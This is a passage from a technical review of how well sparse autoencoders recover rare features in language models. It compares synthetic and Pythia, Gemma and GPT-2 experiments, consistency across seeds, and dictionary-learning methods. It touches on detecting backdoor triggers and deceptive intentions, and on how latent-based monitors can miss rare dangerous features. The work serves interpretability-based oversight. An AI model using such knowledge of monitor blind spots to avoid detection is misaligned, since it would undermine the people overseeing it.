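So far every feature has had the same strength. Brill's derivation starts with a separate constant for the size of each pattern's loss and then sets them all to 1, and Michaud and colleagues also give every discrete feature a strength of 1. Putting the size back in is easy. If a feature has strength a when it fires, missing it costs a² each time, so p_i in the formulas becomes

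p_i × a_i²

If the feature that is 1,000 times rarer is also 10 times stronger, its value to the loss is only 10 times lower. With s = 1.5 and all the other features unchanged, an SAE then needs about 5 times as many latents to reach it in the discrete case, instead of 100 times as many, and about 6 times as many with b = 0.25, instead of 250 times as many. If the feature were 32 times stronger, its strength would offset its rarity.

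Weakness lowers a feature's value to the SAE, just as rarity does. A feature at a third of the usual strength is worth as little as one that is nine times rarer. If the penalty is λ for each active latent, a discrete feature of strength a is worth a latent only if a² is greater than λ. A weaker feature stays missing however common it is and however wide the SAE is.

Nobody knows how strong safety-relevant features are. A trigger phrase that has to override a model's normal behaviour might produce a large feature, while a subtle intention to mislead might not, but both are guesses. A direction can also strongly affect a model's behaviour while adding little to the length of its activations, and an SAE's reconstruction error depends only on the length.

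Activation size varies in real models. Zaher and colleagues noticed that a few unusually long activations in each layer could dominate the average error, so they trimmed the extremes before fitting their scaling laws.

### Where the assumptions fail

Subspaces at right angles are incompatible with superposition, in which feature directions overlap. If a rare feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a common latent's, that latent can already reconstruct a quarter of the rare feature's squared size, so a new latent would be worth only three quarters as much as the model predicts. If several existing latents can together reconstruct most of the feature, it might never get its own.

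Some latents also respond to more than one feature, contrary to the model's assumption. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this for feature absorption, and it is also true of latents for combinations of features. If two unrelated features are each active on 10% of tokens, they occur together on 1%, and a latent for the pair would let the SAE use one active latent instead of two on those tokens. Using one fewer latent on 1% of tokens can easily be worth more than having a latent for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens. Combinations of common features therefore compete with rare features for latents, much as tiling does, even if every feature is discrete. Since the model leaves this out, it probably overestimates how far down the ranking an SAE will get.

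The assumption of perfect optimisation is also optimistic. Real SAEs have dead latents and, in experiments on synthetic data, learn rare features slowly. Their training data is also limited. Brill analysed limited data separately, for an ideal learner that can learn any pattern it has seen at least once, and found that the number of patterns it learns grows as the number of examples to the power 1/s. At s = 1.5, a feature 1,000 times rarer needs 100 times as many latents but 1,000 times as much data, so an SAE could easily run out of examples before it runs out of latents.

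Finally, the model counts a feature as found once it has a single latent. This is reasonable for a discrete feature, but a circular feature's single latent might fire on only one arc of the circle, which would make it a poor detector.

### Which regime are real SAEs in?

Michaud and colleagues leave this open because neither s nor b is known for a real language model. They tried to estimate s from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked latents by firing frequency and found that the log-log slope of frequency against rank, between the 100th and 10,000th latents, was −0.74 in one SAE and −0.57 in another. They took this to suggest an s of about 1.5 to 1.7. That appears to be a slip, since by their definition the slope is −s, which would make s about 0.6 to 0.7.

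With s below 1, any positive b is greater than s − 1, which would be good news. However, the slope can't stay this shallow indefinitely, because the average number of active features would grow without limit. Tiling would also flatten the curve by spreading a common feature's firings over many latents. The slope is therefore weak evidence about the true features. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts s between 1.07 and 1.34.

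Another approach is to look for latents that point in almost the same direction, since there should be many of them if thousands of latents tile one small manifold. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1, but these may have been duplicates. The test works best for curves and simple surfaces, because even 10,000 latents spread over a sphere in eight dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.9 to their nearest neighbours.

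Evidence from Anthropic is encouraging for one manifold. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The count, from 1 to 150, lies along a twisting curve that fits almost entirely in six dimensions. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers. In its dictionary of 10 million latents, only ten covered the curve, close to the two per dimension at which tiling stopped in the toy experiments. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in nearly the same way, and Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the pathological behaviour does not seem to occur here. They did find some splitting, with separate latents for the same range of counts in lines of different widths.

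The results of Bhalla and colleagues, including McGrath, are less comforting. They trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and picked out the latents that best reconstructed each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as they included more latents than the manifold's dimensions required, and it did so well past that number. On the manifold of calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, and others responded to the decade. So SAEs do use extra latents on common manifolds. But the reconstruction results are averaged over SAEs of two widths, so they don't show whether the number of extra latents keeps growing with width, which b depends on.

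How much an SAE splits its features also depends on its settings. On 48 synthetic manifolds with known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues got more compact representations with about four active latents than with more or fewer. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity in small networks trained on simple logical tasks. The number of features kept rising as the dictionary grew unless the L1 penalty was strong enough to make it level off. A result for one SAE design may therefore not hold for another trained on the same model.

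The most recent test supports the idea that SAEs learn features in order of frequency. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. Many features in the small SAEs were present in all the larger ones, and SAEs trained on different datasets shared the features that were common in both datasets. These results fit the discrete case well, but they don't rule out the pathological regime, because there too a wider SAE learns the same common features and adds rarer ones in order, only much more slowly.

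Reconstruction scaling laws can't settle the matter either. Zaher and colleagues fitted them to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. Five sixths of the way through the network, they found an exponent within about 0.03 of the 0.18 that Gao and colleagues had measured at the same relative depth in GPT-4. In the allocation model, an exponent of 0.18 could result from either s = 1.18 with features that are discrete or quick to learn, or b = 0.18 with a larger s.

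This ambiguity doesn't affect the prediction of how wide an SAE needs to be. At the best allocation, the next latent lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the frequency of the most common feature that doesn't have a latent yet. If the loss falls as N^(−0.18), that frequency must fall as N^(−1.18), whichever regime the SAE is in. This is slightly faster than the 1/N that Templeton and colleagues measured on Claude. At this rate, recovering a feature 1,000 times rarer takes an SAE with about 350 times as many latents. The estimate still depends on the model's other assumptions, including that features are equally strong. It also varies by layer. In Gemma 2, the exponent was lower in the middle of the network, so rare features there would take more latents to reach.

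The regime matters more for deciding how to improve SAEs. If common manifolds take up most of the latents, a design that discouraged tiling could free millions of them for rarer features without widening the SAE. If features are mostly discrete, such a design would have no wasted latents to free.

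## Clustered synthetic data and Pythia-160M: recovery and repeatability by frequency

The allocation model predicts where latents would go if training worked perfectly. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic data to see where the latents actually went. The true features of Pythia-160M are unknown, so for that model they then trained the same SAE from several random seeds and checked whether the same latents appeared each time. They call this agreement across seeds consistency, and argue that researchers should report it routinely.

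Their consistency score is the MCC between the decoder directions of two SAEs trained with different seeds. On synthetic data they could also compute the MCC between an SAE's decoder directions and the true features, and so test whether agreement between seeds is a good proxy for recovery.

### Enough latents, too many and too few

Each synthetic activation was a sum of a few random feature directions with random strengths. Song and colleagues set k, the number of active latents in their TopK SAEs, to the true number of active features. They varied the ratio of latents to features.

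| Regime | True features | Latents | MCC with true features | MCC between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Redundant | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Compressive | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the matched regime, the TopK SAEs found almost exactly the right directions from every seed, while ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored only 0.63 against the true features. An older theorem on dictionary learning shows why such close agreement is possible. Any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly with k latents at a time must be identical, apart from the order and scale of the latents. The theorem assumes that no two different combinations of k latents give the same activation, and that the data contain enough different combinations.

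The second condition is a problem for rare features. If two unrelated features are each active on one token in a million, they occur together on one token in a trillion, so no realistic dataset contains all the combinations. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that SAEs will agree on rare features.

With twice as many latents as features, the SAEs still found nearly every feature, but the seeds agreed much less. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match one feature almost equally well, and different seeds settle on different ones. The two scores also average over different latents, since the comparison with the true features counts only the best 80 and the comparison between seeds counts all 160. If the best 80 scored 0.95 in both comparisons, the other 80 would need to average 0.59 to bring the score between seeds down to 0.77.

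Both scores fell when there were ten times as many features as latents, and the 0.75 overstates how well the features were recovered. It averages over 80 pairs, so the 720 features without a latent don't lower it. Chance alone can also give a high score when there are few dimensions. A nearly identical run, which the paper says used 20 dimensions, scored 0.74, but in 20 dimensions a random direction has a similarity of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 random directions.

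### Ten clusters of features

In these experiments every feature was equally common. To vary the frequencies, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten clusters of 80. For each sample, they picked one cluster and activated eight of its features. The probability of picking the i-th most common cluster was proportional to 1/i (a tail exponent s of 1), so the most common cluster supplied about 34% of the samples and the rarest about 3.4%.

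They trained TopK SAEs with 80 latents on this data, paired each latent with a true feature, and counted the pairs in each cluster. The number of latents in a cluster was roughly proportional to p^1.4, where p is the cluster's probability. By this formula, the most common cluster gets about 38 latents and the rarest about 1.5, although each cluster has 80 features. A cluster one-tenth as common gets about 1/25 as many latents. Recovery, measured by MCC, was also better in the more common clusters.

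The 1.4 is a rounded figure. Song and colleagues fitted the exponent separately for four values of s, and the last two columns here follow from their fits:

| Tail exponent s | Fitted exponent of p | Latents for the commonest cluster | Latents for the rarest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.34 | 36 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 1.46 | 43 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 52 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.26 | 61 | 0.2 |

Song and colleagues call the ratio of a cluster's latents to its features its local redundancy. A single SAE can have more latents than it needs for common clusters (locally redundant), about the right number for others (locally matched) and too few for rare ones (locally compressive). These categories are helpful for thinking about a real SAE, but the ten-cluster experiment doesn't show all three, because even the most common cluster had only about one latent for every two features.

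If each cluster kept the same share of latents in wider SAEs, the most common cluster would have one latent per feature at a width of about 170, and the rarest would reach that point at about 4,300. At that larger width, the most common cluster would have around 2,000 latents for its 80 features. The shares would probably change before then, because adding latents to a fully covered cluster does little to lower the loss.

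None of these features is rare by language model standards. With s = 1, each feature in the rarest cluster is still active on about one sample in 290.

### Why the split is so steep

Power-law losses can't produce this split in the allocation model, because they make the number of latents proportional to p^(1/(1+b)), and that exponent is below 1 for any positive b. With b = 1, for example, the most common cluster would get about 16 latents and the rarest about 5.

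The most likely reason for the difference is that the formula describes latents that share one feature, while each cluster contains 80. A second latent on the same manifold helps less than the first, but a second latent in a cluster can represent another feature that is just as common, and so on up to the 80th feature. If the features were completely separate, the best allocation would give all 80 latents to the most common cluster, because each of its features is twice as common as any in the next cluster. Peng and colleagues prove a similar result. Under certain conditions, an SAE that is too small to represent every feature recovers the most common ones, and a larger SAE also recovers less common ones. The measured split lies between this all-or-nothing allocation and the more gradual one with power-law losses.

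The rarer clusters probably got some latents because the features overlap. With 80 features in 20 dimensions, a latent for one feature also reconstructs part of others, so each new latent on the same cluster helps less. An exponent of 1.4 would require the benefit of the n-th latent to fall as n^(−0.71). With power-law losses, the benefit falls faster than 1/n, and with separate features it doesn't fall until every feature has a latent.

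The SAEs may also have missed the best division of latents among clusters. Song and colleagues trained them without the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues used to revive dead latents, which could have hurt the rarer clusters. The exponent also depends on how latents are assigned to clusters. The split was less skewed when Song and colleagues looked at which clusters activated each latent instead of pairing latents with features. These are reasons not to assume that the exponent of 1.4 carries over to language models. The skew is still real, because mostly random pairing would have given each cluster about eight latents.

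### A longer tail

Ten clusters give the frequency distribution only a short tail, so Song and colleagues also built a dataset with 50,000 clusters of eight features each, or 400,000 features in all (one caption in the paper gives 5,000). Cluster frequency fell slightly faster than 1/rank down to rank 40,000, and in proportion to rank^(−30) after that, so the last clusters almost never appeared. They compared autoencoders trained from different seeds at widths of 80, 160, 1,000 and 10,000.

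In the two narrowest SAEs, latents that fired more often were only slightly more consistent. The relationship was clearer with 1,000 latents and strong over a wide range of frequencies with 10,000. Song and colleagues think a wider SAE has enough latents to cover the common clusters but still too few for the rare ones.

But the experiment tests less of the tail than its 400,000 features suggest. The SAEs had 100,000 training examples, and a cluster at rank 10,000 would appear in about one of them. Most of the 40,000 rarer clusters were probably missing from the data, so no SAE of any width could have learned them.

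The cluster size is also a problem. As the paper describes the data, each sample activates eight features from one cluster, and each cluster has only eight. A cluster's features would then always be active together, and many other sets of eight directions would fit the data just as well. Peng and colleagues likewise note that their own theory can't separate two features that always occur together. Part of the disagreement between seeds in this experiment may therefore come from the cluster size rather than from rarity.

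### Pythia-160M

For the real model, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens, using activations from layer 8. They ran three seeds of each design and kept the settings that gave the most agreement. TopK SAEs with 20 active latents did best, with an average similarity of 0.82 between seeds. Sorting the pairs of latents by firing frequency gave this result:

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs of latents | Mean similarity | Spread (±) |
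|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The rarest latents match least well, but still much better than chance. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, where a random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 others. The spread is large, so some of these latents had a nearly identical counterpart and others had no close one. A latent at these frequencies would fire between about 50 and 1,200 times in 500 million tokens.

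These 127 latents make up less than 1% of the dictionary, and if they had all matched perfectly, the average score would have risen by only about 0.004. An SAE can therefore have an excellent consistency score even when its rarest latents are unreliable.

The table may exaggerate the effect of frequency. Song and colleagues assign each pair the lower of its two firing frequencies. If a common latent has no true counterpart and is paired with a rare one, the pair counts as rare and its low similarity reduces the similarity reported for the rare group. The frequencies in the table are also those of latents rather than features. A rare latent may represent a rare feature or a small piece of a common one, so low similarity among rare latents doesn't directly measure how well the SAE recovers rare features.

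Latents with similar directions do seem to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain each latent from the text that activated it most, then rate how alike the two explanations in each pair were. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. The rarest group's average similarity falls in this second range. In one pair with very low similarity, the first latent responded to mathematical markup and the second to the start of code blocks in Go and Rust.

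### Does rarity explain the disagreement?

Other studies find a weaker or less regular link with frequency. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of their latents, and two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each, shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, the latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs, while those that fired least often tended to appear in only one. But between these extremes, many of the latents unique to one SAE fired more often than the widely shared ones.

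In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it had a close match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. This agrees with the trend in Song and colleagues' table, but 0.18% is 1,800 firings per million tokens, which is not very rare.

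In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against frequency as the main explanation. They tried to predict from a single SAE which latents would reappear in SAEs trained with other seeds. They scored predictions by the chance that a stable latent ranks above an unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Firing frequency alone scored 0.61 on Pythia-70M, about 0.57 on Pythia-160M and 0.49 on GPT-2. On Pythia-70M, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary scored 0.82. Combining six statistics gave 0.87, and leaving out frequency made no difference.

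However, Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens (about 76 times per million), which rules out every latent in the two rarest groups of Song and colleagues' table. The two results are compatible if frequency matters mostly below that cutoff, where a latent has few examples to learn from. Lim and colleagues' result may still be relevant to rare features, because latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. A latent for one of many similar cities might be more repeatable than an equally rare latent for an unusual backdoor trigger, but nobody has tested this.

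### What a second seed can reveal

If a rare latent doesn't reappear when the SAE is trained with another seed, it may be an accident of the random starting values. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no concepts, and few of the latents were stable across seeds. Many of them still scored high for interpretability, so a convincing explanation of a latent is not enough to show that it reflects something the model learned.

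A latent can also fail to reappear because it is one of several valid ways to represent the same subspace. Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in the 96 SAEs, together they covered nearly the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 80 in generic directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently. If a dangerous feature lay in such a plane, every SAE would contain its information, but a monitor that read a single latent might work with one seed and fail with another.

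Disagreement can also come from too little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. They didn't separate rare latents from common ones, but rare latents would presumably need the most tokens. More data doesn't remove all disagreement, since about 8% of latents in the GPT-2 experiments were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

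A latent can be stable across seeds and still be wrong. If two features always occur together in the training data, every seed may learn the same mixture of them. The same can happen if k is too small, because the SAE then has to merge features that are active at once. Song and colleagues warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may be a sign of this. Matches between SAEs trained on different text are stronger evidence than matches between seeds, since features that always occur together in one dataset may occur separately in another. Peng and colleagues found that 26% to 59% of features matched between SAEs trained on different datasets, but most of these features were common in both datasets.

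Agreement also depends on the SAE design, but the studies contradict one another about which design is most consistent. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.47 for ReLU SAEs and 0.82 for TopK. Paulo and Belrose instead found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, who counted 0.3% of ReLU latents as unstable against 10% for TopK at about the same L0. Dead latents may explain part of the conflict, because Song and colleagues include them in the average and their ReLU SAEs had many. In the GPT-2 comparison, the ReLU SAE was more stable but explained less of the variance, 83% against 89% for TopK.

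No consistency score can detect a feature that every SAE missed. In the five-feature example from the first section, two SAEs that learned only A to D would match perfectly, but neither would have a latent for E. Training with more seeds gives a rare feature more chances to appear. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight, and some of these had good explanations. When Paulo and Belrose compared two of the seeds, one unmatched latent with a clear explanation responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several seeds and built new SAEs from the most repeatable ones, with little loss of explained variance. That filter could remove a latent for a rare dangerous feature.

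## Sixteen synthetic settings: recovery as the tail grows longer

In Song and colleagues' skewed experiments, the SAEs had fewer latents than there were features, so they had to miss some features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead gave every SAE one latent per true feature. They varied the number of features and the tail exponent separately, which makes their study the most direct test so far of how a long tail affects recovery.

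### The design

Each synthetic activation has 768 dimensions, like those of Pythia-160M, and is the sum of about 60 active features. The features have random directions, fire independently of one another and have a strength close to 1 when they fire. Choi and colleagues combined four feature counts (3,072, 6,144, 9,216 and 12,288) with four values of the tail exponent s (0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0) to get sixteen settings. At s = 0, every feature is equally common. For each setting, they generated a million activations and trained each type of SAE on them for five passes, from three random seeds. For the SAEs with a fixed k, they tried three values of k and reported the best.

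Since about 60 features are active however many there are, adding features also makes each one rarer. Their formula implies that the rarest feature occurs once in about this many samples:

| True features | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 51 | 100 | 160 | 440 |
| 12,288 | 200 | 410 | 650 | 2,000 |

Even in the hardest setting, the rarest feature occurs in nearly 500 of the million samples, or about one in 2,000. A concept active on one token in 2,000 would be common in a language model, so these experiments test a moderately long tail rather than extreme rarity.

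### How much is skew and how much is size

The next table gives the MCC on directions for each method. Random directions would score about 0.15. MP is the Matching Pursuit SAE, and iSAE is a variant of TopK that allows negative values and adds a penalty to keep its directions distinct. ConSDL is Choi and colleagues' own method.

| True features | s | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP | iSAE | ConSDL |
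|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 3,072 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 3,072 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 6,144 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 6,144 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
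| 6,144 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 6,144 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 9,216 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 12,288 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
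| 12,288 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 12,288 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 12,288 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

For TopK, the number of features matters more than the skew. With 3,072 equally common features, the score is 0.98. Raising the skew, s, to 1 lowers it to 0.75, while quadrupling the number of features instead lowers it to 0.18, close to chance.

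Something about the larger setting other than the greater rarity of each feature must cause this drop. With 12,288 equally common features, each occurs in about one in 200 samples. With 3,072 features and s = 1, half of the features are rarer than that, yet TopK still scores 0.75.

At the two largest sizes, TopK scores higher when the tail is longer. With 12,288 features, its score doubles from 0.18 to 0.36 as s goes from 0 to 1. This is probably because a skewed distribution has some very common features, which are easier to pick out than any feature in an even distribution. If so, the improvement comes from the common features and doesn't help with finding rare ones.

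ReLU SAEs handle large numbers of features better, but skew worse. They score 0.97 with 6,144 equally common features, but skew alone lowers their score to 0.33 with only 3,072. The Matching Pursuit SAE's score falls even more abruptly, from 0.93 at s = 0.5 to 0.25 at s = 0.7. Some of this may be a failure of training rather than a limit of the design. At s = 1, the ReLU SAEs had negative explained variance at every size, which means they reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess would have. The formula also makes the six most common features active in every sample at s = 1, so they act more like a fixed offset than like concepts, and some designs may handle that badly.

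The MCC on coefficients, which compares the latents' values with the true strengths, is lower still. At s = 1, TopK gets 0.58 with 3,072 features and 0.14 with 12,288. Anyone using a latent as a monitor would be relying on its values.

These scores are averages over every feature, and Choi and colleagues don't break them down by frequency. A score of 0.75 could mean that every feature has a fairly good match, or that 70% have a perfect match and the rest match no better than chance.

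### The amortisation gap

An SAE's encoder calculates all of its latents in a single pass, using the same weights for every input. This is amortised inference. Training the encoder takes a lot of compute, but running it afterwards takes little. The alternative is to solve a separate optimisation problem for each activation to find the few latents that best reconstruct it. The encoder is usually less accurate than this, and researchers call the difference the amortisation gap.

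A rough calculation shows why it is difficult to identify the active features in one pass. Suppose an encoder already had the true feature directions and measured how far the activation extends along each. The 60 or so active features overlap slightly with every other direction, and in 768 dimensions these overlaps add up to a random error of about 0.3 on each latent. If the encoder counted everything above 0.5 as active, it would wrongly count about 140 inactive features when there are 3,072 features in total, and about 570 when there are 12,288. A trained encoder can do better, but more features still mean more chances for a false match.

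FISTA, a standard algorithm for the per-sample problem, avoids many of these errors by working in steps. It starts with every latent at zero, adjusts the values to reduce the reconstruction error, subtracts a small amount from each so that weak ones return to zero, and repeats. Once the right latents reconstruct the activation, little error is left for the wrong ones to reduce.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to show how much the method can matter. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, a suitable nonlinear method needs only about 920 dimensions, while reading off each concept with a linear function needs about 20,000. The smaller figure comes from this formula, where m is the number of features and k the number active at once, leaving out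 a constant factor:

dimensions needed ≈ k ln(m / k)

For Choi and colleagues' largest setting, it gives about 320 dimensions. They had 768, so in theory the features should be recoverable.

To measure the gap, Choi and colleagues kept the dictionaries of their trained SAEs fixed and replaced the encoders with 50 steps of FISTA. These are the results for equally common features:

| SAE | True features | MCC on directions | MCC on coefficients, encoder | MCC on coefficients, FISTA |
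|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the tail is long, FISTA still helps much more with a good dictionary than with a bad one. At s = 1, it raises TopK's score from 0.58 to 0.65 with 3,072 features, but only from 0.141 to 0.144 with 12,288.

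Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to dictionary learning. In their experiments, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tried when it used the true dictionary. Using an SAE's dictionary did not close the gap, because many of the SAE's directions were substantially wrong.

They also tested SAEs on new combinations of familiar features. For example, features 1 and 2 might occur together in training, as might 2 and 3, while 1 and 3 occur together only in the test. The encoders did worse on such combinations because they had adapted to the ones seen in training. This could be a particular problem for rare features, since if a feature has appeared only a few hundred times, most of the combinations it later appears in will be new to the encoder. Neither paper tests this directly.

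### ConSDL

If the dictionary is the problem, better coefficients during training could help fix it, because each training step moves the directions of the latents that were active. When the wrong latents fire, training moves directions it should have left alone. Running FISTA after training is too late to prevent this.

Choi and colleagues' method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder and uses FISTA throughout training. Each step goes as follows:

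1. FISTA finds coefficients for each activation using the current dictionary, with an L1 penalty that keeps most of them at zero.
2. The penalty makes the remaining coefficients too small, so the method fits them again without it, keeping the same latents active.
3. With the coefficients held fixed, the method adjusts the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra penalty pushes apart latents that are active on the same sample and point in nearly the same direction.

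ConSDL scored at least 0.97 on directions in all twelve settings with s up to 0.7, and between 0.92 and 0.95 at s = 1. It used the same million samples as the SAEs, so the data contained enough information to find most of the features. At these frequencies, the main obstacle to recovery is the SAE rather than the rarity of the features.

But rarity may still play a part. Going from s = 0 to s = 1 lowers ConSDL's score by about 0.06 at the smallest and largest sizes, while quadrupling the number of features lowers it by only 0.02. In the hardest setting, ConSDL averaged 0.92, so it could have missed more than 1,000 features completely if it matched the rest perfectly, and those might well be the rarest. It also had about twice as many latents active per sample at s = 1 as there were active features. No one has shown that ConSDL would find a feature that occurs once in a million samples.

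It is also unclear which part of the method makes it work. Per-sample inference isn't enough by itself, because the Matching Pursuit SAE also works out its latents step by step and did badly with a long tail. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried an older form of dictionary learning that alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates, which beat SAEs on small problems but failed on large ones. Choi and colleagues couldn't get it to train stably, so they left it out of their comparison.

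Their tests on Pythia-160M suggest that it lacked a refitting step and a similarity penalty. With FISTA alone, 9,767 of 12,288 latents were dead. Refitting the coefficients without the sparsity penalty reduced this to zero but left about 3,200 near-duplicate latents, which the similarity penalty removed.

Using ConSDL to search for rare features in a large model would take a lot of compute. With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, training took about ten times as long per token as for a TopK SAE, and Choi and colleagues didn't test more latents than that. Much of the extra width might also go to splitting concepts into narrower ones. In the two language models and two image models they tested, 45% to 55% of the repeatable ConSDL latents at a width of 3,072 had two or more close counterparts at 12,288, compared with 12% to 37% for ReLU SAEs. For example, one latent for plants corresponded to separate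 latents for species, crops and flowers.

ConSDL's lead is also much smaller on real models. On 113 text classification tasks with Pythia-160M, its best single latents scored 0.73 on average, the same as BatchTopK's.

### A tail that reaches one sample in 316,000

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer tail and checked which features the SAEs found. The data had 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. All the SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

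They made two versions of the data. In one, every feature was active in one sample in 160. In the other, they drew the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. Half of the features in this second version are rarer than about one sample in 2,200, which is already rarer than anything in Choi and colleagues' sixteen settings. The second version has no tail exponent because its frequencies don't follow a power law.

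When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

When feature frequencies varied, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, and almost none were in the long tail. Matryoshka SAEs found a few more mid-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones.

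The two TopK results are the clearest evidence that an uneven distribution hurts recovery, because only the frequencies differed between them. The number of features, the dimensions and the average number active were the same. If TopK had found features strictly in order of frequency, the 43% it recovered would extend down to features that appear in about one sample in 1,100. For the other designs, the cutoff would be near one in 35. The rule that Templeton and colleagues found on Claude would predict a cutoff of about one in 3,200 for this many latents, so TopK is within a factor of three of it and the others are much further off. The rarest features may also have had too few examples for any method to learn them.

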